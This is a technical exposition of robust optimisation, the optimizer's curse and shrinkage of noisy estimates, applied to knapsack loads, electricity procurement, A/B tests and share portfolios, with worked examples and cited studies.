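The bounds assume independent errors. Cargo left in the rain violates this assumption because every item is heavier than listed. With 200 packed items, a deviation of 1 kg each and a Γ of 37, the margin is 37 kg. If the errors are independent and symmetric, the risk of overload is at most about 0.57%. If all the items instead share a single error, uniform between −1 and +1 kg, the load exceeds the margin whenever that error is above 0.185 kg, which happens 41% of the time.

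Bertsimas and Sim have a second model for such cases. It traces the errors to a set of independent sources, such as humidity or a badly calibrated scale:

$$a_j = \bar a_j + \sum_k g_{jk} z_k,$$

where $g_{jk}$ is the effect of source k on weight j. The total effect of source k on the load is at most $|\sum_j g_{jk} x_j|$. The budget now limits how many *sources* can take their worst values, and the protection is the sum of the Γ largest effects. The program remains linear, and the number of sources replaces n in the bounds.

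With one shared source, this gives a margin of 200 kg, or full protection. If half of each item's deviation comes from a shared source and half from a source of its own, there are 201 sources, and a 1% risk requires a Γ of about 34. The shared source contributes 100 kg and the next 33 sources contribute half a kilogram each, for a margin of 116.5 kg, which removes about half of the saving from partial protection. The planner also has to identify the shared sources and estimate how strongly each one affects the weights, which may be harder than estimating the range of each weight.

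The simple bound requires only that the errors be independent and have a mean of zero. Bertsimas and colleagues state it for symmetric errors, but the derivation above does not use symmetry, and neither does Iancu's version require it. The tighter bound does require symmetry. For example, if a single error equals +0.1 ten times out of eleven and −1 otherwise, its mean is zero, but a plan with no margin fails 91% of the time rather than half the time.

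A nonzero mean deviation is more dangerous. If the true weights of 200 equal items exceed their estimates by an average of a tenth of the maximum deviation, the bias alone uses up 20 kg of the 37 kg margin. This bias can arise even if the estimates are right on average across all the available items, because the solver tends to select items whose weights are underestimated.

### Robust plans that waste value

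A second weakness, which affects robust optimisation in general, is that the robust counterpart ranks plans only by their worst case, so it cannot distinguish between two plans with the same worst case, even if one is better in every other respect. *Pareto Efficiency in Robust Optimization* (Iancu and Trichakis, 2014) shows that the standard method can therefore return needlessly poor plans.

Return to the company choosing a plan under uncertain prices, and add a plan C:

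| True objective | Plan B | Plan C |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast prices | 92 | 96 |
| Slump | 80 | 80 |
| Boom | 95 | 95 |

Plans B and C both guarantee 80, so a solver may return either. The nominal plan earns 100 at forecast prices, which makes the price of robustness 8 for B and 4 for C. By choosing B over C, the company gives up an extra 4 at forecast prices without raising its guarantee.

*Tutorials on Advanced Optimization Methods* (2020) defines a robust solution as *Pareto optimal* if no other plan does at least as well for every member of the uncertainty set and better for some member. C meets this condition among these plans, but B does not.

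The remedy is to solve the robust counterpart and then optimise again, choosing among the plans that reach the best guaranteed value the one that does best in one further scenario. For linear problems, *Adjustable robust treatment-length optimization in radiation therapy* (2019) reports Iancu and Trichakis's result that this always gives a Pareto optimal plan if the scenario lies in the interior of the uncertainty set. An average that gives some weight to all the extreme cases is such a scenario. If another plan were never worse and sometimes better, it would also be better on that average, so the second step would have chosen it instead. In the example, the averages are 89 for B and 90.3 for C.

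The nominal data are not always a safe choice for this second step. In the Californian electricity study, for example, prices could move only in the harmful direction, so the forecast is a corner of the uncertainty set, and a plan that performs best there can still be inferior elsewhere in the set.

Iancu and Trichakis tested the idea on portfolios, inventories and project schedules and found a significant potential gain. The second problem is no harder to solve than the first, and the guaranteed value stays the same. This seems a complete answer to the objection as far as ties are concerned. It doesn't help when a plan guarantees 79 instead of 80 and earns 99 at forecast prices, because the second step considers only plans with the best guarantee. To find that plan, the company would have to accept a slightly lower guarantee, for example by reducing Γ. (The knapsack load cannot waste value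 in this way, since the items' values are certain and any two optimal loads are worth the same.)

### Setting the budget in practice

Choosing Γ directly is hard because few planners have a view on how many of 200 coefficients will go wrong together. Bertsimas and Sim's probability bound lets the planner choose an acceptable level of risk and calculate Γ from it.

The reply works for a single constraint with many independent errors. In a plan with several constraints, the risks can add up. A 1% risk in each of PILOT4's 410 constraints could mean a high risk of breaking at least one. Keeping the combined risk below 1% means allowing each constraint a risk of 1 in 41,000. The simple bound then sets Γ at 4.6√n instead of 3.0√n, so the budgets rise by only about half.

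The bound is less helpful when the objective itself is uncertain. It then limits the probability that a plan will cost more than its guaranteed value, but a planner also wants to know whether the plan will cost less than the alternatives. In recent applications, planners therefore tend to try a range of budgets and compare the results.

*Robust Procurement Planning for Community Choice Aggregators* does this for electricity prices in California. Its unprotected plan includes more solar capacity than the law requires, on the assumption that the surplus can be sold at forecast prices. As Γ rises, the plan includes less solar and much lower exports, while imports hardly change. The guaranteed cost has risen by about 14% once 28% of the prices can take their worst values, and the increase then levels off at about 15%.

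The study presents the flattening as a sign that further protection adds less and less to the guaranteed cost. That is true, but the same shape would appear in any problem where only the objective is uncertain. For a fixed plan, the protection function adds deviations from largest to smallest, so it rises more and more slowly with Γ. The best guaranteed cost at each Γ is the minimum of these curves, so it flattens too. Raising Γ when it is already high adds little to the guaranteed cost because few harmful price changes are left to guard against, and for the same reason it brings little benefit.

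The study suggests a budget of 8% as a reasonable compromise because it cuts the "downside cost premium" by about half, from 1.3% to 0.6%. This premium is the gap between a portfolio's average cost in the worst 5% of test runs and its cost at forecast prices. But the gap narrows mainly because the portfolio's cost at forecast prices rises from 5.2 to 5.5 billion dollars, or about 6%. In the worst 5% of runs, the portfolio with the 8% budget cost 5.6 billion dollars on average, compared with 5.3 billion for the unprotected one. A planner who cares about actual bills would do better to compare these two averages, which show that the unprotected portfolio is cheaper even in the worst runs.

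An Italian study of uncertain prices reached a different answer. In *Revisiting the use of Robust Optimization for optimal energy offering under price uncertainty*, D'Andreagiovanni, Felici and Lacalandra (2016) planned the daily output of 15 power-generating units. For each hour of the day, they used the average price over four weeks as the estimate and set the largest deviation to the gap between that average and the lowest price. (In some versions they first dropped the lowest 10% or 20% of prices.) They solved the problem for every Γ from 0 to 24 hours, ran each schedule against the following week's actual prices, and repeated this for 24 periods in 2014.

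The best budget was always between 1 and 4 hours. For the first unit, with no prices dropped, it earned 5.8% more than no protection and 40.5% more than full protection. For the second unit, the gains were 5.0% and 212%. Full protection did badly because it assumes the lowest price in every hour, and a unit often cannot cover its costs at those prices, so it stays off.

The gain over no protection is more surprising. A schedule's profit is its output times the price, minus generating costs, so its expected profit depends only on the expected prices. If the four-week averages had equalled the expected prices, no schedule could have had a higher expected profit than the unprotected one. The protected schedules must have gained from errors in the estimates or from chance. The likely error is that the averages were too high in the hours when the unprotected schedule ran the units. A small Γ corrects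 for this because it keeps a unit off unless the forecast profit exceeds the loss from a few bad hours.

Some of the gain also comes from hindsight. D'Andreagiovanni and colleagues chose the best budget using the same test weeks in which they measured its profit, whereas a company has to choose Γ beforehand. For the third unit, with no prices dropped, even the best positive budget earned 0.1% less than no protection. The gap between the best budget and full protection is too large for hindsight to explain, but a company that fixed Γ in advance should expect to gain less than 5% or 6% over no protection.

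## Picking the best of several noisy estimates

The best budget of uncertainty in the Italian power study probably looked better than it was, because the researchers chose it after seeing the results. The same happens when people measure several options with some error and choose the one that scores highest, as investors do with shares and web companies do with page designs.

In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) showed that the highest of several estimates is too high on average, even if each estimate is unbiased, meaning that its errors average zero. Here the errors are in the objective and every option is workable, whereas in PILOT4 and the knapsack the errors were in the constraints and could make a plan unworkable.

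### Why the winner disappoints

Let $\mu_i$ be the true value of option i, which an analysis with unlimited time and money would find. Let $V_i$ be the estimate from the analysis the decision-maker can afford. Write w for the option with the highest estimate and t for the one with the highest true value. Then

$$V_w - \mu_w \;\ge\; V_t - \mu_w \;\ge\; V_t - \mu_t.$$

The first step holds because w has the highest estimate, and the second because t has the highest true value. The right-hand side averages zero over the errors, because $V_t$ is unbiased and the errors don't affect which option is t. The average of the left-hand side, which Smith and Winkler call the *expected disappointment*, is therefore at least zero. It is above zero whenever the errors can put another option's estimate ahead of t's. This is the simplest kind of Goodhart effect, since random error is enough to produce it.

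When three options are all truly worth 0 and their estimates have independent normal errors with standard deviation 1, the highest estimate averages 0.85. This figure is from Smith and Winkler, and Ben-Haim (2019) reproduces it in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*. Muehlhauser (2011), in *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It*, quotes a textbook passage that gives the figure for 30 options.

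| Number of options | Expected disappointment |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 30 | about 2 |

Disappointment is smaller when the options really differ, because the best one then wins more often. Smith and Winkler also considered three options truly worth −Δ, 0 and Δ. The disappointment figures in their 2006 paper were wrong, and Smith and Winkler's *Correction* (2007) replaced them:

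| Δ | Disappointment, as first printed | Disappointment, corrected | Chance of choosing the best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 98% |

Smith and Winkler attribute the mistake to an error in their simulation model. The old figures seem to compare the winning estimate with the true value of the *best* option instead of the chosen one. If so, they are useful in their own right, because Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, split disappointment in the same way:

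$$\underbrace{V_w - \mu_w}_{\text{disappointment}} \;=\; \underbrace{(V_w - \mu_t)}_{\text{excess over the best option}} + \underbrace{(\mu_t - \mu_w)}_{\text{regret}}.$$

*Regret* is the true value lost by not choosing the best option. At Δ = 1, the disappointment of 0.54 consists of an excess of 0.22 and a regret of 0.32. A large disappointment does not show that anyone chose badly. Disappointment is largest at Δ = 0, where regret is zero because every option is equally good.

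These figures assume independent errors. Suppose two options have equal true values, and each estimate is equally likely to be 1 too high or 1 too low. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, and the expected disappointment is 0.5. If both estimates always err in the same direction, the expected disappointment is zero. Shared errors invalidated the knapsack's probability bound, but they do little harm when choosing between options that share them equally.

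### Two ways to discount an estimate

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a *prior*, a probability distribution for the true values before the analysis. They describe this as "disciplined skepticism". If the prior is normal with mean m and standard deviation τ, and the estimate has normal errors with standard deviation $s_i$, the average true value given the estimate is

$$\hat\mu_i = m + b_i (V_i - m), \qquad b_i = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + s_i^2}.$$

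This *posterior mean* lies between the estimate and the prior mean $m$. Statisticians call the adjustment *shrinkage*. A precise estimate has a $b_i$ near 1 and hardly moves, while a very noisy one moves almost all the way to $m$.

A decision-maker who picks the option with the highest posterior mean has an expected disappointment of zero, because an option's posterior mean is its expected true value given the estimates. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) shows that this choice is also at least as good on average as picking the highest estimate, since no option has a higher expected true value. Both results hold for any number of options, but only if the prior matches the distribution that the true values come from.

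The robust rule needs no prior. Its uncertainty set includes all true values within $k$ standard deviations of their estimates, so an option's worst case is $V_i - k s_i$. The robust counterpart picks the option with the highest worst case.

Chernozhukov, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Learning with Confidence*, set k so that all the true values lie above their worst cases at once with a chosen probability, such as 95%. The bound then holds for whichever option is chosen, so it needs no further correction for selection. With independent normal errors, 95% probability requires a k of 1.64 for one option, 2.57 for ten and 3.28 for a hundred.

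Ben-Haim avoids fixing k by having the decision-maker name the lowest acceptable value instead. The decision-maker then chooses the option that can withstand the largest error, in multiples of its own $s_i$, before its value falls below that minimum. Suppose one option has an estimate of 10 with noise 4, and another has an estimate of 9 with noise 1. Someone who needs at least 8 should choose the second, which can withstand an error of one standard deviation, while the first can withstand only half a standard deviation. Someone who needs at least 9.5 should choose the first, because the second falls short even if its estimate is exactly right.

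### Three comparisons

Suppose that true values have a prior mean of 5 and a prior standard deviation of 2.

| Comparison | Estimate | Noise | Posterior mean | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal noise, k = 1 | 9 | 2 | **7** | **7** |
| | 7 | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| Noisy favourite, k = 1 | 10 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| | 9 | 1 | **8.2** | **8** |
| Certain runner-up, k = 2 | 8 | 1 | **7.4** | 6 |
| | 6.5 | 0 | 6.5 | **6.5** |

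When both estimates are equally noisy, shrinkage multiplies their distances from the prior mean by the same factor, and the robust rule subtracts the same amount from each. Neither can change their order, whatever the value of k, so the price of robustness is zero, and so is the gain in true value. Only the forecast changes, falling from 9 to 7. *The optimizer's curse*, a 2026 post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, likewise locates the problem in the over-optimistic forecast rather than in the decision. The forecast matters when the decision-maker has another use for the money. If a safe alternative is worth exactly 8, the uncorrected estimate of 9 would lead them to turn it down. But adding that alternative makes the noise unequal.

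The highest estimate, 10, is noisy. Its $b_i$ is only 0.2, so four-fifths of its lead over the prior mean is probably luck. Both rules switch to the option with the estimate of 9. The switch lowers the estimated value from 10 to 9, so the price of robustness is 1, but it raises the expected true value from 6 to 8.2.

At k = 2 the robust rule picks the runner-up, which is known to be worth 6.5. The price of robustness is 1.5, and this time the expected true value also falls, from 7.4 to 6.5. The other option has only about a 16% chance of being worth less than 6.5.

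### When caution improves the choice

The last two cases come down to the same subtraction. The expected overestimate of an option is $V_i - \hat\mu_i$, the amount that shrinkage removes. Switching from a favourite to a more precise option changes the expected true value by

$$\text{(favourite's overestimate} - \text{other option's overestimate)} - \text{price of robustness}.$$

The noisy favourite has an expected overestimate of 4, and its rival has one of 0.8. Switching to the rival avoids 3.2 of expected overestimation and gives up 1 in estimated value, a net gain of 2.2. With the certain runner-up, switching avoids only 0.6 and gives up 1.5, a net loss of 0.9. Switching improves the choice if the favourite's estimated lead is smaller than its extra expected overestimation.

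The formula also shows how large k should be. Shrinkage removes the same amount as the robust rule would with

$$k_i = \frac{s_i (V_i - m)}{\tau^2 + s_i^2}.$$

The appropriate k is 1.0 for the estimate of 10 and 0.8 for the estimate of 9, so k = 1 is about right for both. For the estimate of 8 it is 0.6, so k = 2 removes more than three times the appropriate amount. No single k is right for every option, because the appropriate discount depends on how surprising the estimate is as well as how noisy it is.

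Longer lists call for a larger k, since the highest of many noisy estimates is usually more surprising. Suppose a decision-maker has ten options with noise 1 and then adds ten with noise 4, all with true values from the same prior. Numerical integration gives these averages:

| Rule | Estimate of the chosen option | True value of the chosen option |
|---|---|---|
| Highest estimate, ten precise options only | 8.4 | 7.8 |
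| Highest estimate, all twenty | 12.0 | 6.7 |
| Robust rule with k = 1, all twenty | 11.5 | 7.4 |
| Robust rule with k = 2, all twenty | 9.9 | 7.7 |
| Highest posterior mean, all twenty | 9.3 | 7.8 |

Adding the noisy options raises the winning estimate by 3.6 but lowers the true value of the chosen option by about 1, which is over-optimisation. A decision-maker who wasn't prepared to discount the noisy options would have done better to ignore them. The robust rule with k = 2, which was too cautious for the certain runner-up, raises the true value by 1.0 here and so recovers nearly all of the loss. Its price of robustness is 2.1.

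Chernozhukov and colleagues prove a more general version of this protection. Suppose no true value is below its worst case, and the best option's estimate is at most q standard deviations too low. Then

$$\mu_w \;\ge\; V_w - k s_w \;\ge\; V_t - k s_t \;\ge\; \mu_t - (k+q)\, s_t.$$

The regret is therefore at most $(k+q)s_t$, which depends only on the noise in the best option. If several options tie for best, the bound uses the most precise of them. When k = 0, the bound depends on the noisiest option, because a wild estimate can get it chosen. The protection is weaker if the best option is hard to measure, since a large k may then rule it out.

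They apply their rule to 14 American social programmes, using estimates of the benefit from each dollar of net public spending. Choosing the highest estimate would give the whole budget for an age group to a single programme. Their rule divides the money among programmes, which lowers the estimated return but makes the estimate more precise.

Berman and colleagues seem to find the opposite, that choosing the treatment with the highest uncorrected average gives the lowest regret. But their simulations give every treatment the same variance. If the groups are also the same size, the averages are equally noisy, and discounting them cannot improve the choice. A correction that discards data can even make it worse.

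Robust choice and shrinkage differ most clearly when every option looks poor. Suppose one option has an estimate of 3 with noise 4 and another has an estimate of 3.5 with noise 1. The robust rule picks the second at any k, as does simply taking the highest estimate. The posterior means are 4.6 and 3.8, so shrinkage picks the first. The first option's low estimate is only weak evidence that it is worse than average, because it is so noisy, while the second's is fairly strong evidence. The robust choice's expected value is therefore 0.8 lower, even though the price of robustness calculated from the estimates is zero.

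The robust rule can still be the right choice for somebody who needs a guarantee. A borrower who defaults below 6.5 might give up 0.9 in expectation to be certain of reaching 6.5. *Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026) describes a result that supports this use. Among rules with a high-probability limit on regret, a decision-maker loses almost nothing by considering only those based on confidence sets. Someone who cares only about the average outcome has no such reason to prefer the robust rule.

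### Where the prior comes from

Muehlhauser calls the Bayesian remedy "rather straightforward". *The Optimizer’s Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (Coverage Critic, 2019), by a former research analyst at the charity evaluator GiveWell, argues that it is unworkable for most charitable funding. The remedy suits an organisation with many past estimates and accurate measurements of the results. Few charities have such records, and some causes are too new to have any. Treating all outcomes as equally likely does not solve the problem, because "a state of ignorance is not a probability distribution". Writing down an intuition as a number does not solve it either, and can make a guess look like a well-founded method.

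GiveWell's recommendation of deworming charities rests on follow-ups to a single study, and analysts had to put numbers on several vague judgements to apply the results elsewhere. GiveWell says in *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models* that it does not know whether its adjustments for the optimizer's curse are correct. Checking them would require the true values, which it typically does not observe. Ben-Haim likewise questions where the probabilities come from, and offers the robust rule as an alternative.

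But choosing without a prior still requires a judgement. Taking estimates at face value gives the same ranking as shrinkage with an infinite τ, which treats a value of a million as no less plausible than a value of 5. The robust rule replaces the prior with a choice of k, and k = 1 and k = 2 can lead to different decisions. It also needs the noise levels, which may be just as uncertain when the errors come from doubtful assumptions instead of random sampling. Coverage Critic sensibly suggests favouring options that look good under several different models, but the number of favourable models is also a noisy score, so the option that scores highest will still tend to be overrated.

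A rough prior is often good enough for choosing an option, even if it is too rough for forecasting the option's value. The noisy favourite example assumed a prior mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2. The option with the estimate of 10 would become the better choice only if the standard deviation exceeded 7.7 or the mean exceeded 8.7, so someone unsure whether the mean is 4 or 6 can still choose with some confidence. The objection is strongest when plausible priors lead to different choices, and then more research on the leading options is probably more useful than a better formula.

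A wrong prior still causes errors. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* points out that people who know little tend to use a prior that is too wide, which shrinks the estimates too little and removes only part of the bias. A prior that is too narrow is worse, because it can shrink the estimate for a truly exceptional option until the option looks ordinary.

### Priors learned from online experiments

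Internet companies have the records that charities lack. In an A/B test, a company shows different versions of a product to randomly chosen users and usually launches the version that does best. Large platforms run thousands of these tests at a time. *MUSE* (2025) notes, in a review of earlier research, that adding up the measured effects of only the significant experiments can inflate the total.

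Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, estimate the spread of true effects from past experiments at Meta and use it as the prior. In their simulations, a correct prior removed the selection bias however strict the launch threshold was. They did not have to model the threshold, because they were estimating the effects of many different changes from one population. A company that tested a single change repeatedly and kept only the successful tests would have to correct for the selection explicitly.

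Their simulations also show that ordinary shrinkage can be less accurate than the raw estimates when a few true effects are far larger than a normal prior would allow. Their hybrid method therefore shrinks extreme estimates less. With a prior mean of 0 and τ and s both equal to 1, ordinary shrinkage halves every estimate, so it takes 1 off an estimate of 2 and 5 off an estimate of 10. The hybrid method takes 0.89 off the estimate of 2 and 0.38 off the estimate of 10.

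Mudd and colleagues then tested the methods on 167 real experiments that Meta had repeated on new samples. Compared with raw estimates, ordinary shrinkage reduced the average error in predicting the repeat result by 12%, and the hybrid method by 21%. The repeat results are noisy too, so the improvement in predicting the true effects may be larger. Some of the gain probably comes from reducing ordinary noise rather than correcting selection bias, though the split is unclear. Strong selection bias would normally push the coverage of 90% intervals below 90%, but the 2025 version of *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, by Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues, reports 92% coverage for such intervals around the raw estimates.

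The same bias appears when software runs the search. *SAGE* (2026) describes a system that repeatedly tests new prompts for a language model and promotes the winners. Chaining the measured gains gives an improvement of 29.4%, which the paper calls optimistically biased. The noise in each test was larger than the spread of true effects, so correcting for it by shrinkage moves each result more than halfway back to the average. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) examines companies that use one fitted model both to choose a policy and to predict its benefit. It constructs a case in which the model predicts a gain even though no policy has any benefit.

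A company without a usable prior can split its data, choosing the winner on one part and estimating its effect on the other. The forecast is then unbiased, because luck in the first part has no influence on the second. But the company has less data to choose with, so it picks the wrong version more often. Berman and colleagues found that cross-fitting, which swaps the roles of the parts and averages the results, gave the least biased forecasts when the versions were similar, but that the raw estimate was better when they differed greatly.

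Corrections also make forecasts more variable. If a company replaces its current version only when it is confident that the new one is better, the added variability may hide a real improvement and lead the company to keep the inferior version.

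## A share portfolio built on uncertain returns

An investor in shares also works from noisy estimates, but doesn't have to choose just one share. When money is spread over many shares, an error in one estimate can offset an error in another. How well robust optimisation uses this effect depends on the size and shape of the uncertainty set.

### From one share to 150 and back

Bertsimas and Sim's *The Price of Robustness* includes a problem with 150 shares. Per unit of money invested, share i returns 1.15 + 0.05i/150 on average, and can return up to 0.0236√i more or less. The safest share therefore returns 1.150 ± 0.024, and the riskiest returns 1.200 ± 0.29. The investor maximises the guaranteed return for a given budget of uncertainty Γ, here the number of shares that can return their minimum at once. Bertsimas and Sim then simulated each portfolio 10,000 times, with every share's return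 independently set to the top or bottom of its range.

| Γ | Portfolio | Mean return | Standard deviation | Lowest return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | the riskiest share | 1.200 | 0.29 | 0.911 |
| 20 | all 150 shares | 1.168 | 0.013 | 1.125 |
| 45 | the safest share | 1.150 | 0.024 | 1.127 |

With no protection, the investor puts all the money into the share with the highest average return. With a protection budget of Γ, the investor subtracts the Γ largest possible losses from the portfolio's average return, where the possible loss on a share is its deviation times the amount invested in it. A large holding in one share creates a large possible loss, so the best portfolio evens out the possible losses. Even at Γ = 1 the money is spread over about 40 shares, and from Γ = 17 the portfolio contains all 150. The possible loss on each holding is then about 0.1% of the total investment, with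 4.3% of the money in the safest share and 0.35% in the riskiest.

This portfolio stays the same until Γ reaches 40, while its guaranteed return falls as 1.168 − 0.00102Γ. Holding only the safest share guarantees 1.127 at any Γ of 1 or more, because a single share can have only one bad result. The two guarantees are equal at about Γ = 40, and beyond that the solver moves all the money into the safest share.

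Raising Γ from 20 to 45 increases the price of robustness from 0.032 to 0.050 and nearly doubles the standard deviation, but lifts the lowest simulated return by only 0.002. Even this gain is misleading, since the safest share returns 1.127 half the time, while the spread portfolio returns less than that in only about 4 runs out of 10,000. With Γ at 45, the investor gives up diversification to guard against a net 45 bad results among 150 independent shares, which has a probability of about 1 in 10,000.

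### Optimising with estimated means

The simulation used the same average returns as the optimisation, so protection could reduce risk but not raise the expected return. Real investors have to estimate those averages. If a fund's monthly returns have a standard deviation of 5%, an estimate of its mean monthly return from ten years of data has a standard error of about 0.46 percentage points, roughly as large as the monthly return investors hope to earn above cash.

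Most work on this problem starts from Markowitz's mean-variance model of 1952, in which the investor maximises expected return minus a penalty for variance. In *The Markowitz Optimization Enigma*, Michaud (1989) argued that the model's major problem is its tendency to maximise the effects of errors in the inputs, and that without constraints it can do worse than splitting the money equally among the assets. *Error Maximization*, a book chapter for investors, explains that the optimiser puts too much money into assets whose returns the investor has overestimated, or whose risks and correlations the investor has underestimated. Adding asset classes usually makes this worse. This is another case of the optimizer's curse, but here borrowing and short selling (selling borrowed shares to profit if they fall) can also magnify the errors.

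*1/N* (DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal, 2006) gives an extreme example. Two assets each have a true mean return of 8% a year and a volatility (standard deviation) of 20%, and their returns have a correlation of 0.99. The right portfolio is half of each. If the investor estimates the first asset's mean at 9%, the model puts 635% of the portfolio in the first asset and −535% in the second. This portfolio has a forecast return of 14.4%, but it will earn 8% on average, with a volatility of 26% instead of 20%.

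Kritzman dismissed Michaud's account as hype in 2006, using two example portfolios, as Michaud (2019) recounts in *Comment on: Kritzman*. *Error Maximization* also lists the belief that optimised portfolios are hypersensitive to input errors as a fallacy. A good argument for this view is that the weights change most when assets are close substitutes, which is when the choice between them matters least. If the investor in the example could not sell short, the same error would put everything into the first asset, which has the same mean and almost the same volatility as the right portfolio. The argument is much weaker when short selling is allowed, as the 26% volatility shows.

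### The comparison with equal weights

*Optimal Versus Naive Diversification* (DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal, 2009) is the best-known test of these models. It compares 14 models with the 1/N rule, which puts an equal share of the money in each of N assets, on seven datasets of monthly returns. Each month, the main test fitted each model to the previous 120 months of returns and measured the resulting portfolio's return over the next month. No model consistently beat equal weights on the Sharpe ratio (the mean return above cash divided by its standard deviation), the certainty-equivalent return (the mean return minus the variance penalty) or turnover.

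The 2006 draft gives these monthly Sharpe ratios for three of the datasets:

| Dataset | Mean-variance, fitted to all the data | Mean-variance, out of sample | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| US sectors | 0.385 | 0.079 | 0.188 |
| Country indices | 0.209 | −0.072 | 0.128 |
| US stock portfolios and four factors | 0.536 | −0.003 | 0.175 |

The first column shows what the optimiser could achieve with hindsight. For the country indices, the out-of-sample weight on the world index ranged from −80,009% to 256,461%. This range is partly due to rescaling each portfolio so that its weights add up to 100%, which inflates them when the long and short positions nearly cancel. But DeMiguel and colleagues found similar results when the investor could also hold cash.

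A short calculation shows how much data the optimiser needs. Let $\mu$ be the true mean returns above cash and Σ their covariance matrix, and suppose the investor penalises variance by ρ/2. The ideal portfolio is $\Sigma^{-1}\mu/\rho$, and its certainty-equivalent return above cash is $S_*^2/2\rho$, where $S_*$ is the highest attainable Sharpe ratio. Estimating the means from M months of data adds noise with covariance Σ/M. The noise makes the portfolio deviate from the ideal, which costs N/(2ρM) on average. Equal weights, held in the right proportion to cash, earn $S_{ew}^2/2\rho$. The optimiser therefore comes out ahead only if

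$$S_*^2 - S_{ew}^2 > \frac{N}{M}.$$

With 25 assets and Sharpe ratios of 0.15 and 0.12, this requires about 3,100 months. DeMiguel and colleagues also get about 3,000 months for 25 assets and 6,000 for 50, using parameters from the US stock market.

### Robustness as extra risk aversion

Goldfarb and Iyengar, and later Garlappi, Uppal and Wang, built the estimation error into the optimisation. Their approach protects against all mean returns in an ellipsoid around the estimates $\hat\mu$. In its simplest form, the set is

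$$(\mu-\hat\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (\mu-\hat\mu) \le \kappa^2.$$

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the lowest mean return in this set for a portfolio x is

$$\hat\mu^\top x - \kappa s, \qquad s = \sqrt{x^\top \Sigma x}.$$

The robust investor therefore subtracts κ times the portfolio's standard deviation s, and then the usual penalty $\rho s^2/2$. For a given s, the highest estimated return is Hs, where $H = \sqrt{\hat\mu^\top\Sigma^{-1}\hat\mu}$ is the highest estimated Sharpe ratio. It remains to choose s to maximise

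$$(H-\kappa)s - \tfrac{\rho}{2}s^2.$$

The answer is s = (H − κ)/ρ if H is above κ, and zero otherwise. Without robustness, it is H/ρ. An investor who can hold cash therefore buys less of the same mix of shares, as if ρ had risen to ρH/(H − κ).

The effect can reverse if the investor demands a guaranteed return instead of penalising variance. In *Sparsity Regularized and Robust Mean Variance Portfolio Selection Under Ellipsoidal Uncertainty*, Akkaya, Yayla and colleagues (2026) find the portfolio with the least variance that reaches a target return for every mean in the ellipsoid. The mix of shares is again the same, but the holding is H/(H − κ) times its size without robustness, because the investor needs a bigger position to reach the target even if the means are bad. With H = 0.4 and κ = 0.1, this investor holds a third more in shares than without robustness, while the investor who penalises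 variance holds a quarter less.

Scaling the portfolio down can prevent large losses, but it can't correct a bad mix. Take the 25 assets again, with ten years of data. The unprotected portfolio has an expected loss, in certainty-equivalent terms, of about eight times what the ideal portfolio would gain. The best fixed scaling factor is

$$\frac{S_*^2}{S_*^2 + N/M} \approx 0.10,$$

which has the same form as the shrinkage factor for a single noisy estimate. An investor who cut every holding by 90% would turn the loss into a gain, but only 10% of the ideal one. Equal weights would earn 64% of it.

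### The shape of the set

If the investor can't hold cash, the weights have to add up to 1 and the mix does change. The first-order condition is the same as for an ordinary mean-variance investor with risk aversion ρ + κ/s. As κ grows, the portfolio moves from the mean-variance solution towards the minimum-variance portfolio, which ignores expected returns.

The two-asset example shows how far the solution moves. Suppose the estimates come from ten years of data, and the investor chooses κ so that the ellipsoid contains the true means with 95% probability. The example uses ρ = 2.14, which makes 635% the nominal solution. The table also includes a round set with the same 95% probability, which treats the errors in the two means as independent, with equal standard errors.

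| Portfolio | Weight of the first asset | Certainty-equivalent return, estimated | Certainty-equivalent return, true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | 635% | 7.2% | 0.8% |
| Robust, ellipsoid shaped by Σ | 264% | 6.0% | 3.4% |
| Robust, round set | 52% | 4.3% | 3.7% |

With the ellipsoid, the price of robustness is a drop of 1.2 percentage points in the estimated objective, while the true objective rises by 2.5 points. With the round set, the drop and the rise are both 2.9 points.

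The ellipsoid allows a large position because two assets with a correlation of 0.99 move almost together, so ten years of data should give a fairly precise estimate of the difference between their means. This is correct if the correlation is right and stays the same, which is a lot to assume for real shares. The round set ignores the correlation, and its penalty is proportional to the length of the weight vector, $\sqrt{\sum_j x_j^2}$. Among portfolios whose weights add up to 1, the one with equal weights has the smallest length. A robust investor with a very large round set would therefore choose the 1/N rule, which makes the rule's good record less surprising.

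The same penalty appears in distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), which protects against a set of probability distributions around the historical one. *Bayesian Distributionally Robust Merton Problem with Nonlinear Wasserstein Projections* (2025) describes a mean-variance model whose set contains every distribution within a certain distance of past returns. The model's robust counterpart is an ordinary problem with a penalty on the size of the weights, added to both the portfolio's standard deviation and its return target. The planner can choose how to measure that size.

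A ten-index example from Bertsimas and colleagues gives some evidence that the shape of the uncertainty set matters in practice. When they altered every past return by up to 5%, the change severely distorted the results for the ellipsoidal portfolios and two other methods. The trade-off between return and risk for the budgeted portfolios hardly moved, although the budgeted set had looked too cautious on the original data.

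### Realised performance

The 2006 draft by DeMiguel and colleagues describes Garlappi, Uppal and Wang's robust portfolio but gives no separate results for it. The robust portfolio is a mixture of the mean-variance and minimum-variance portfolios, which had both done poorly, and DeMiguel and colleagues reasoned that its performance must fall between theirs. But a mixture can outperform both portfolios because their errors partly cancel.

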